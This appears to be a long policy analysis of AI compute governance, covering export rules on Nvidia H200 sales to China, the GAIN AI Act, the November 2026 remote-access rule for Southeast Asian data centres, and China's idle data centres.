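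The signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little compute, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which together own about 36 per cent of the world's AI compute. Nvidia and SpaceX do supply other companies with compute, but the auditors' task is to check the safety of models, and the published terms do not require them to measure anyone's workloads.

The accord is also voluntary. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that missing a deadline carries no penalty. The companies may have signed partly because they had seen in June what Commerce could do to a single product, though none has given that as its reason.

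Having only six companies to deal with made it easier to arrange a meeting. Compute partly explains that number, because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. But the high cost of training kept the group small both when H100s rented for $1.70 an hour and when they were scarce. Neither event is good evidence that a shortage strengthens the state, and neither tested whether a government can learn about a workload that its owner wants to hide.

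Outside auditors could still help with the problem of internal use. Google and Meta have signed the accord, and an auditor already inside either company could compare its list of training runs with its records of chip use. The companies would have to agree to this, since they choose and pay the auditors.

### When the monitor is also a competitor

Scarcity gives large compute owners power over other developers. When a cloud is sold out, its managers decide which customers can grow, though nobody elected them and they do not have to explain their choices. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *Computational Power and AI* (2023) that control of compute was already concentrating power over the industry. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff warned in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories could affect other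 developers' access to compute and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners.

Anthropic makes much the same complaint as a customer, warning in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may learn about its business and compute needs in ways that "could inform their competitive strategies". A monitoring law would make the problem worse if it required these companies to study their customers' workloads more closely than they do for billing. Providers could reduce the risk by sending the data straight to the regulator and keeping it from their own model developers.

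Heim and colleagues acknowledge the competition inquiries in the United States and Britain but expect oversight to have a limited effect on competition, because it would apply only to providers with large AI clusters and to workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that paperwork will overwhelm small companies, but it is less convincing on capture, the risk that a regulator comes to serve the companies it depends on. A government that gets most of its information about AI from five companies will find it difficult to punish any of them, and those companies will strongly influence which workloads it treats as suspicious.

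The June episode shows how this might work. Amazon, which also builds AI models, raised a concern about a product made by its customer Anthropic, and the product was offline the next day. The Miami Herald observed that a cloud company able to trigger government action against a laboratory gains a new kind of leverage over all the laboratories that rent from it. But Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it also stood to lose from the shutdown, and the simplest explanation is that its researchers were worried about what they had found. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that officials negotiated the settlement in private, which leaves the next company with no published criteria to follow, and proposes that the Commerce Department publish some.

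Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators, rather than cloud companies, decide who gets access. This would deal with part of the problem, because a public rule would give a refused developer someone to appeal to. But it would not create more chips, and in a shortage the cloud company would still decide who waits until 2028. In a glut, a laboratory that disliked its cloud company's monitoring could more easily move to another with spare capacity. A glut would therefore weaken cloud companies' power over laboratories, but it would also make the companies' records less complete.

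## The January 2026 rule that ties chip exports to US supply

Customer checks, training thresholds and monitoring depend on the compute market indirectly, through chip prices and how badly sellers need customers, but one US export rule depends on it directly. Since 15 January 2026, companies have had no realistic chance of a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to China unless they certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order.

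The Bureau of Industry and Security used to review such applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. It now reviews them case by case. The change followed President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

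### What the exporter has to certify

The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H200 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

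The supply test requires the exporter to certify two things. First, it will not fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay "any existing or new orders" from US customers for use in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. This covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so a delay to a US order for B200s would count against an export of H200s. Second, the Chinese order will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users.

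Under a separate cap, an exporter's total shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, measured in TPP since the product's launch.

An independent US laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment, on American soil, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, and that Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on imports of similar chips the same week.

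The remaining conditions concern the people who will use the chips. The exporter must give the bureau:

- the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping out military users, intelligence agencies and companies on the Entity List, including those that would use the chips remotely
- a description of the buyer's physical security
- a list of any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places

A cloud company that buys the chips needs the bureau's approval to share the weights of a model trained on them with anyone not named in the application.

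The bureau expects about 100 extra applications a year and estimates the added paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. This seems very low for a certification that covers all of a company's American orders. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters about the work of collecting the information and the risk of certifying it.

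### How the supply test changes with the market

Suppose American customers are waiting for Blackwell chips and Nvidia wants to make 50,000 more H200s for China. TSMC makes both chips with closely related processes, so capacity used for the H200s could probably have produced Blackwells instead. An honest exporter would struggle to certify that the order takes no capacity from American customers. In a glut, nobody in the United States is waiting and TSMC has spare capacity, so the same exporter could truthfully certify the same order.

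The rule therefore becomes less strict in a glut, even if no one amends it. A glut is also when a chipmaker with unsold stock has the most to gain from exporting.

| Condition | In a shortage | In a glut |
|---|---|---|
| No delay to US orders | Hard to certify | Easy to certify |
| No diversion of foundry capacity | Hard for newly made chips, easy for existing stock | Easy |
| Cap of half of US volume | Rises as US sales grow | Rises slowly or not at all, but never falls |
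| Laboratory testing | Same | Same |
| KYC and list of remote users | Same duties, and the buyer can be selective about its own customers | Same duties, but a buyer with idle chips has a reason to neglect them |

The cap counts all US shipments since the product's launch, so it does not fall. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers during a boom and none afterwards, it could still export 500,000 during the slump.

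Even in a shortage, the supply test leaves an exporter some room because the rule doesn't define a normal lead time. Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales* quotes the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation as saying that in late 2024, customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. If a year's wait is normal, a customer who waits a year has not been delayed.

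The test also covers only orders placed with the exporter. An American startup that cannot find H200s to rent is a cloud company's customer, not the exporter's, so its wait does not count. The 2026 shortage of memory chips matters only if using them in exports delays an American order.

### The GAIN AI Act

The supply test resembles the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN) Act, which Congress had dropped from the annual defence bill a month earlier. The act would give American customers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern. Exporters would have to certify that US buyers had received a right of first refusal, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

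The first version went further. It put domestic orders ahead of all foreign ones, including those from allies, and called for a ban on exporting the most powerful chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* gives the threshold for export licences as a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's.

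Supporters argued that chips were scarce, based partly on the year-long wait for Blackwell chips, and that American startups and universities should get them first. The stated aim was that US buyers "aren't forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants" (quoted in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*).

Nvidia replied in 2025 that it did not deprive American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition around the world. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop it. The administration worried that the bill would undermine its strategy of flooding global markets with American technology, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). CSIS, a think tank, objected that the bill would restrict even older chips that pose no security threat.

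Nvidia's reply is convincing in a glut, when a right of first refusal would create paperwork without redirecting any chips. It is less convincing in a shortage, because the same foundry capacity cannot serve two customers at once. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since moved closer to the bill's principle, although he did not endorse the bill. He told senators in December that America "should always have access to the most advanced chips first" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

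The Senate passed the measure on 9 October 2025 as an amendment to the defence bill, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks introduced it as a separate bill in November, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The House version omitted it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025), and lawmakers left it out of the final text. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called its exclusion a major win for Nvidia.

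The GAIN Act does not appear to have become law since. In July 2026, three other chip bills were expected to be added to the next defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track their chips abroad regardless of US demand for chips.

### Licences, shipments and the stockpile in Hong Kong

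China was reluctant to buy the H200 from the start. When the bureau released its rule, Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

By July, the United States had approved around ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee on 14 July that the quantity of chips shipped was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

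The two companies received their first chips in August, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that those chips were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them.

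In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but several of the largest had obtained only about 10,000 each. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take almost ten months on 10,000 H200s and about a month on 100,000.

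Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why shipments had stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost at least $15 billion. Kessler's testimony makes large sales before that quarter unlikely. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the stockpile estimate, which came from two unnamed people, was too high.

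### Supply or politics

Nvidia made its $2.4 billion of sales to China while American customers were short of chips, and announced the halt in November, when US rents on multi-year contracts were falling. If the supply test had determined how many chips went to China, Nvidia should have found it hardest to export during the shortage and easier once the market relaxed.

The sales are better evidence than the approvals that Nvidia could pass the test. An applicant can be approved on a promise to submit the certification before the chips leave the country, whereas Nvidia should have certified every shipment by the time of the sales. Outsiders can't check how it did so. Its direct customers may have wanted only newer chips, leaving H200s to spare, or the bureau may have accepted a generous definition of a normal lead time.

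Beijing's import policy explains the small volume much better. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any licensed chips in the stockpile should already have passed the supply test. They still lacked permission to enter the mainland. The Chinese government wanted to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power.

The reason for the halt is less clear. Chinese import limits would be enough to explain it, because Nvidia had little to gain from adding to a stockpile that its customers could not use. But American politics had also turned against the trade, and senators were asking whether Megaspeed, a Singapore customer, had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

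The day before Kress's announcement, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, its first response to the scandal (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

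Huang was back as chief executive by the end of November, when Nvidia announced larger export-control programmes, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026). That did not satisfy the Senate Banking Committee, whose Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said on 3 December that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

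Political decisions therefore determined the outcome, at first mainly in Beijing and then perhaps in Washington too. The supply test may have delayed some applications in the spring, when chips were scarcest, but no public record shows the bureau refusing a licence because of it.

### Security or domestic buyers

The bureau says its conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Suppose Nvidia exports 100,000 chips to China. If American customers would otherwise have bought them, the United States has 100,000 fewer chips and China 100,000 more, so the American lead shrinks by 200,000, and the supply test blocks the export. If the chips would otherwise have gone unsold, the lead shrinks by only 100,000, and the test allows the export.

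The test therefore partly protects a lead in computing power. It protects much less against what a particular Chinese user might do with the chips, because 100,000 H200s can train the same model whether or not an American company wanted to buy them. During a shortage, a strictly applied test would keep those chips out of China, but only because American companies wanted them. Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) likewise presents the rule as favouring domestic investment.

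The rule may not have helped domestic buyers much either. If the estimate of the Hong Kong stockpile is roughly right, hundreds of thousands of H200s sat idle there while American customers were paying more than $6 an hour to rent one. Renting out 600,000 H200s at the $5 an hour SpaceX was asking from early 2027 would bring in $72 million a day. American data centres might not have had the power to run them all, but the rule was supposed to prevent exports from leaving American customers short.

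The conditions on users address security more directly, but they are hard to enforce. The bureau promises to check the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but it would need cooperation from the Chinese authorities or information from the buyer to check who is using chips inside a Chinese data centre.

The volume cap is easier to verify, because Nvidia knows what it has shipped, and it applies in a glut as well as in a shortage. But a boom in American sales raises the amount China may buy later. A fixed annual limit on the total TPP exported to China would avoid this, although the bureau would have to decide how much Chinese computing power it was willing to accept, which the supply test does not require.

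## The November 2026 rule on remote access and the Southeast Asian data centres

The January rule covers chips shipped to China. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid it by renting chips that stayed in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

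Since November 2023, the bureau has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a data centre in Malaysia, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. But the requirement depended on who owned the chips, so a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to the Chinese company, which could then train the same model as if it owned them.

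### The rental business in Southeast Asia

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes giant data centres in Malaysia as a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government chose most of this system for good reasons. The bureau's position was public, and four years passed between the first US controls on AI chips and the rule that closed the remote-access gap.

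Nobody publishes how much of the region's capacity serves Chinese companies. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand has a Chinese owner or tenant. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that compute rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand goes to Southeast Asia, so the region may supply around 15 per cent of the compute Chinese companies use.

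Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, drew the most attention in Washington. US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A headline carried with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alleges that ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. These remain allegations.

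If Megaspeed did send chips to China without a licence, it broke existing rules, whereas the Malaysian data centres that rented chips to Chinese customers were using a gap in the law.

Trade statistics provide some evidence that chips pass through the region. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, compare trade records and find that China reports 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping there. Part of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server, so one that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the average price of the Indonesian and Malaysian shipments was $350,000 to $450,000, which is hard to explain unless many of them contained AI chips.

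### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits on chip shipments.

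Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to subsidiaries of those companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

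The rule controls shipments and transfers of chips, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes it as treating remote access as an export. Whether a shipment or transfer needs a licence depends on whom the data centre serves. The rule therefore seems not to cover chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not passed, would cover such access.

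Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule deals with the obvious ways around the limit. Data centres that share work over a network and operate as a unit count together towards the limit. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips needs a licence once it exceeds the limit, even if someone else imported the chips.

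An exporter's duty depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the sale. US export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and the government can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids finding out. The bureau also expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. In practice, this makes chip sellers responsible for knowing their customers' customers, a duty that the United States never imposed on its own cloud companies.

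Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. This should help ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but someone has to check what the chips are doing. Recommenders and chatbots both handle requests around the clock and get busier when more people are online, so basic usage data may not be enough to tell them apart.

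A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of whom the data centre serves. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Those reports could give the bureau a running count of the chips American companies are installing in the five countries. A monitoring scheme would need the same information for every country.

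### A limit of less than one megawatt

The limit uses the same TPP measure as the January rule. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The limit therefore converts as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | about 54,000 | about 220 |

Together with their servers, 758 H100s draw a little under one megawatt. A 50-megawatt site can hold about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, more than 100 times the limit. So Garcia Herrero is right that the rule covers almost any AI data centre with Chinese customers.

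At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. Training in 8-bit numbers could halve these times, because an H100 works twice as fast at 8 bits. Its TPP would stay the same.

The limit is less of an obstacle to efficient developers. DeepSeek used 2.79 million GPU-hours to train V3, so the same run on 760 similar chips would take about five months. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 would take eight days. A data centre below the limit could also serve a finished model to many users.

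The rule should therefore make it much harder for Chinese companies to train the largest models abroad, though they could still use foreign data centres for smaller projects and inference. AIAIAI.FYI, citing SemiAnalysis, expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and run their models overseas.

The limit applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, so it does not cap the total that one Chinese company can rent from unrelated providers. To find that total, the bureau would have to combine records from several companies in several countries, and the rule does not appear to set up a way to do this.

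Because the limit is set in TPP, rental prices do not affect it. But each generation of chips is faster, so fewer chips are needed to exceed it. If nobody updates the limit, the rule may eventually cover data centres that are tiny by the standards of the time.

### Sellers and lenders have gone further than the law

Nvidia began restricting its customers before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company was demanding a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota from its overseas cloud partners.

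After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips began telling neoclouds that they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report described in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This condition is much stricter than the law, which allows a data centre to provide Chinese customers with the equivalent of 758 H100s without a licence. A seller can ask for a promise to serve no Chinese customers much more easily than it can measure how much compute those customers use at someone else's data centre.

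Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Chosun Biz, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers the customers had already ordered. The rule requires a licence for most of these shipments but does not ban them, so the reported hold also goes beyond what the law requires, at least for now.

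The same report also described lenders putting loans for related projects on hold. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) links to a report that the Malaysian bank Maybank is reviewing its portfolio and that banks want proof of who is using their clients' chips.

The banks have a lot of influence because loans pay for much of the region's construction. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion in syndicated loans (those made jointly by several banks) for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023. Banks from the region provided 31 per cent, European banks 19 per cent and Chinese banks 12 per cent. A bank that refuses to release the next part of a loan can stop a project long before a US official investigates it.

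A provider with Chinese customers can give them up, shrink its service to them below the limit or apply for a licence. Even if it gets a licence, its suppliers may refuse to sell it chips. Operators with Chinese owners are probably in the hardest position, because they are losing their main tenants and cannot use the exemption for US companies. Garcia Herrero finds that the two largest China-linked operators, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 per cent of the capacity of the region's ten biggest operators. Both depend on ByteDance for most of their links to China.

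### Did the rule create a glut?

Ronit Jain, who runs the compute exchange Liquid Compute, told The Business Times that Asia-Pacific neoclouds with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to sell it to American buyers. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies.

SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At the late November price of $7.19 an hour per B300, that would rent about 200,000 B300s for a year or 50,000 for four years. The estimate may include business that will go ahead once a provider gets a licence.

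Prices, however, started falling weeks before the bureau published the rule. Jain's index for the B300 rose steadily from $4.55 in November 2025 and then began to fall during October 2026. It was $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November.

Traders may have expected the rule, since *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported at the end of August that restrictions on remote access were under discussion. Expecting a ban could lower prices, if data-centre owners looked for other tenants early, or raise them, if Chinese companies tried to use as much compute as they could before the deadline. Two prices nearly four weeks apart are not enough to tell whether the decline became faster after 16 November.

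A collapse in Chinese demand is the least likely explanation. The Business Times' *Chinese AI boom sends Hong Kong data centre prices soaring* (2026) reported in August that the wholesale prices Hong Kong data centres offered the largest cloud companies had risen 90 per cent since January. In November, Chinese companies were trying to get H200s out of storage in Hong Kong. They still wanted the chips in Malaysia, but the chips' owners could no longer count on being allowed to serve them.

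On this evidence, the rule probably created a local surplus in a rental market that had already begun to ease. The B300, which Asian owners are trying to sell, was the only one of four Nvidia chips to get cheaper in the last week of November. The rule may have had a larger effect on multi-year rents, since a Chinese tenant's cancelled lease would add to the supply of long contracts, but it was only one of the reported reasons those rents fell.

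A better test would compare the rental price of the same chip in Malaysia and in the United States before and after the rule. Jain's figures are not broken down by region. He is also building an exchange where owners could sell spare capacity, so a story about a sudden surplus helps his business.

A rule of this kind can cause a glut without any change in the number of chips or the demand for them. It bars providers from serving some customers, which leaves more chips for the permitted customers and worsens the shortage for the excluded ones. Some of the surplus spreads to the US market as Asian providers offer their spare capacity to American buyers.

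This may also change who owns the compute. US companies can still bring chips into the five countries without a licence, so they are well placed to take over space that Chinese tenants leave. If the hyperscalers do, more of the region's compute will belong to companies that already report to the US government. If the chips go to many small buyers instead, regulators will find them harder to track.

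### Today's rent against tomorrow's chips

Providers with debts and idle chips have good reason to keep a Chinese customer. As before, they must weigh the lost rent against a possible fine, but under the November rule they could also lose access to future chips. That penalty is weaker in a glut, because access to new chips is worth much less when few customers want to rent them.

Suppose a provider rents 1,000 B300s to a Chinese company and has to decide whether to end the contract. In a shortage, it finds another customer in a week at $7.72 per GPU-hour. In a glut, the chips sit idle for 90 days before it finds one at $4.55. Electricity costs 17 cents per GPU-hour. Suppose also that for four years each new chip earns an hourly profit, after all costs, of $2 in the shortage and 20 cents in the glut. These profits are assumed only to illustrate the comparison.

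| | Shortage | Glut |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of giving up the customer | $1.3 million | $9.5 million |
| Profit from one future chip | $70,000 | $7,000 |
| **Future chips whose loss would cost as much** | **18** | **1,350** |

In the shortage, nearly any provider that hopes to grow would give up the customer, but in the glut, a provider would do so only if it planned to buy more chips than it already owns. If the provider thought the bureau had only a one-in-four chance of catching it, the break-even numbers would be four times higher.

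The threat of a ban on buying new chips is weakest against a provider close to bankruptcy, because it cannot afford them anyway and may need its Chinese customer's payments to cover the interest on its loans. The government has stronger penalties for such cases, including the Entity List, which can cut a company off from other US technology as well. A lender can also withhold money that the provider needs now.

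Demand for Nvidia's products is still expected to exceed supply, so a seller that refuses a neocloud in Singapore can usually find another buyer and loses little by being strict. The reports of unsold servers at the end of November suggest that this could change. If it does, the sellers, who enforce the ban on Chinese customers, will be tempted to be less strict, just as cloud companies with idle chips are.

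The known responses so far look more like compliance than defiance, with owners selling chips and looking for American tenants. But a provider that quietly keeps its Chinese customers has no reason to disclose this, and providers with existing Chinese customers have until February to get a licence.

The bureau will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export system. Malaysia could lose chips for every data centre in the country, including those with no Chinese customers. This gives its government a reason to inspect providers itself, especially when chips are scarce.

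### Arguments over the rule and how long it will last

The rule has strong support in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said it would help protect America's lead in AI. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told CNBC that the rule was meant to close off indirect access, including smuggling through Southeast Asia and remote use of data centres in other countries.

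Industry lawyers have focused on the rule's details. Morrison Foerster considers the method of adding up linked data centres one of the main points for companies to raise before the public comment period closes on 19 January. It also calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Companies that followed the bureau's published view of cloud computing will resist any suggestion that they broke the law. That may be why the bureau is threatening existing data centres with future restrictions instead of fines for past conduct.

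Others have questioned how the government made the rule. The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau still has to decide the licence applications, and its decisions will determine whether the rule works as a ban or as a way of supervising Chinese customers. A licensed data centre could keep records for the bureau and cut off a customer if necessary. Neither the data centre nor the bureau can supervise or cut off a customer that moves its work to chips inside China.

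China has threatened countermeasures, and its trade truce with the United States expires on 10 January. Garcia Herrero expects the outcome to depend on talks before then, in which China can use its control of rare earths, the metals that many high-tech products need, as leverage. A provider that expects Washington to relax the rule has a reason to keep its Chinese customers until the February deadline, because it would lose their rent unnecessarily if it evicted them now and the rule changed in January.

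## Idle data centres and black-market chips in China

The November rule cuts Chinese companies off from many of the chips they rented abroad, but as recently as 2025 China had a lot of idle computing power at home. On 24 July that year, Ars Technica's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) described a thriving black market in Nvidia chips. A day later, Reuters (2025) reported that thousands of data centres backed by local governments had created a glut of computing power. Unlike the idle chips, the smuggled ones were well suited to training the largest models.

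### The boom and the idle capacity

In 2022 the central government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme to build data centres in western provinces, where power is cheap, for customers in the east. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found 24.7 billion yuan (roughly $3.5 billion) of state investment in 2024, ten times the 2023 figure. By June 2025, the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. Some investors were already backing out, and Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

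Four unnamed sources told Reuters that the centres were using about 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. MIT Technology Review had reported in March 2025, citing the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were unused. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) quotes a state research centre's utilisation figure of under 5 per cent, but that figure covers ordinary processors in privately held servers, so it doesn't show how much AI chips are used.

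The first two figures agree, but the journalists may have relied on the same industry sources. It is also unclear whether "unused" means that finished buildings have no tenants or that tenants rarely run the chips they rent. Descriptions of the government's target differ in the same way. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an analysis from an Australian think tank, describes a minimum utilisation of 60 per cent for every data centre, while the magazine Sixth Tone describes a goal of getting 60 per cent of data centres online.

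The government's actions are better evidence of a glut than any of these percentages. In 2025 the state planning agency tightened its checks on new projects and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. One of Reuters' sources said the agency also wanted developers to have a buyer for the computing power before building.

### Why the centres stood idle

Solar power can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. But most users were in eastern cities, and a finished model has to answer them quickly. The programme aimed for a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, a target many western centres missed. They lacked fibre-optic cables, and the cost of sending data across the country offset some of the savings on power.

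Distance matters much less for training, because no user is waiting for an answer. The bigger problem for training was the hardware. Many centres mixed Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, such as Huawei's Ascend, which need different software and are hard to combine. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that each developer held only part of the supply of Chinese chips, and that many of these chips had defects. These problems made large training runs difficult, though not impossible.

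Many builders also had no particular customer in mind. Investors expected the government and state-owned companies to buy the compute, and local officials offered subsidies because they wanted the investment. Shaanxi built 22 large data centres even though the programme had not chosen it as a hub. President Xi Jinping eventually asked at a Communist Party meeting whether every province really had to develop artificial intelligence and computing power.

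### A national network to sell spare capacity

The industry ministry responded with a plan to connect the centres and sell their spare capacity. *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (Gong, 2025) describes the aim of agreeing on common standards and identification systems by 2026. A government adviser gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power nationwide. Customers would specify how much compute they needed, and the network would match them with available capacity, regardless of chip type.

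By 2026 the government had two such systems. The industry ministry runs one, and its online marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers by September, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The state planning agency and the National Data Administration are responsible for the other, which monitors computing centres and directs work to them.

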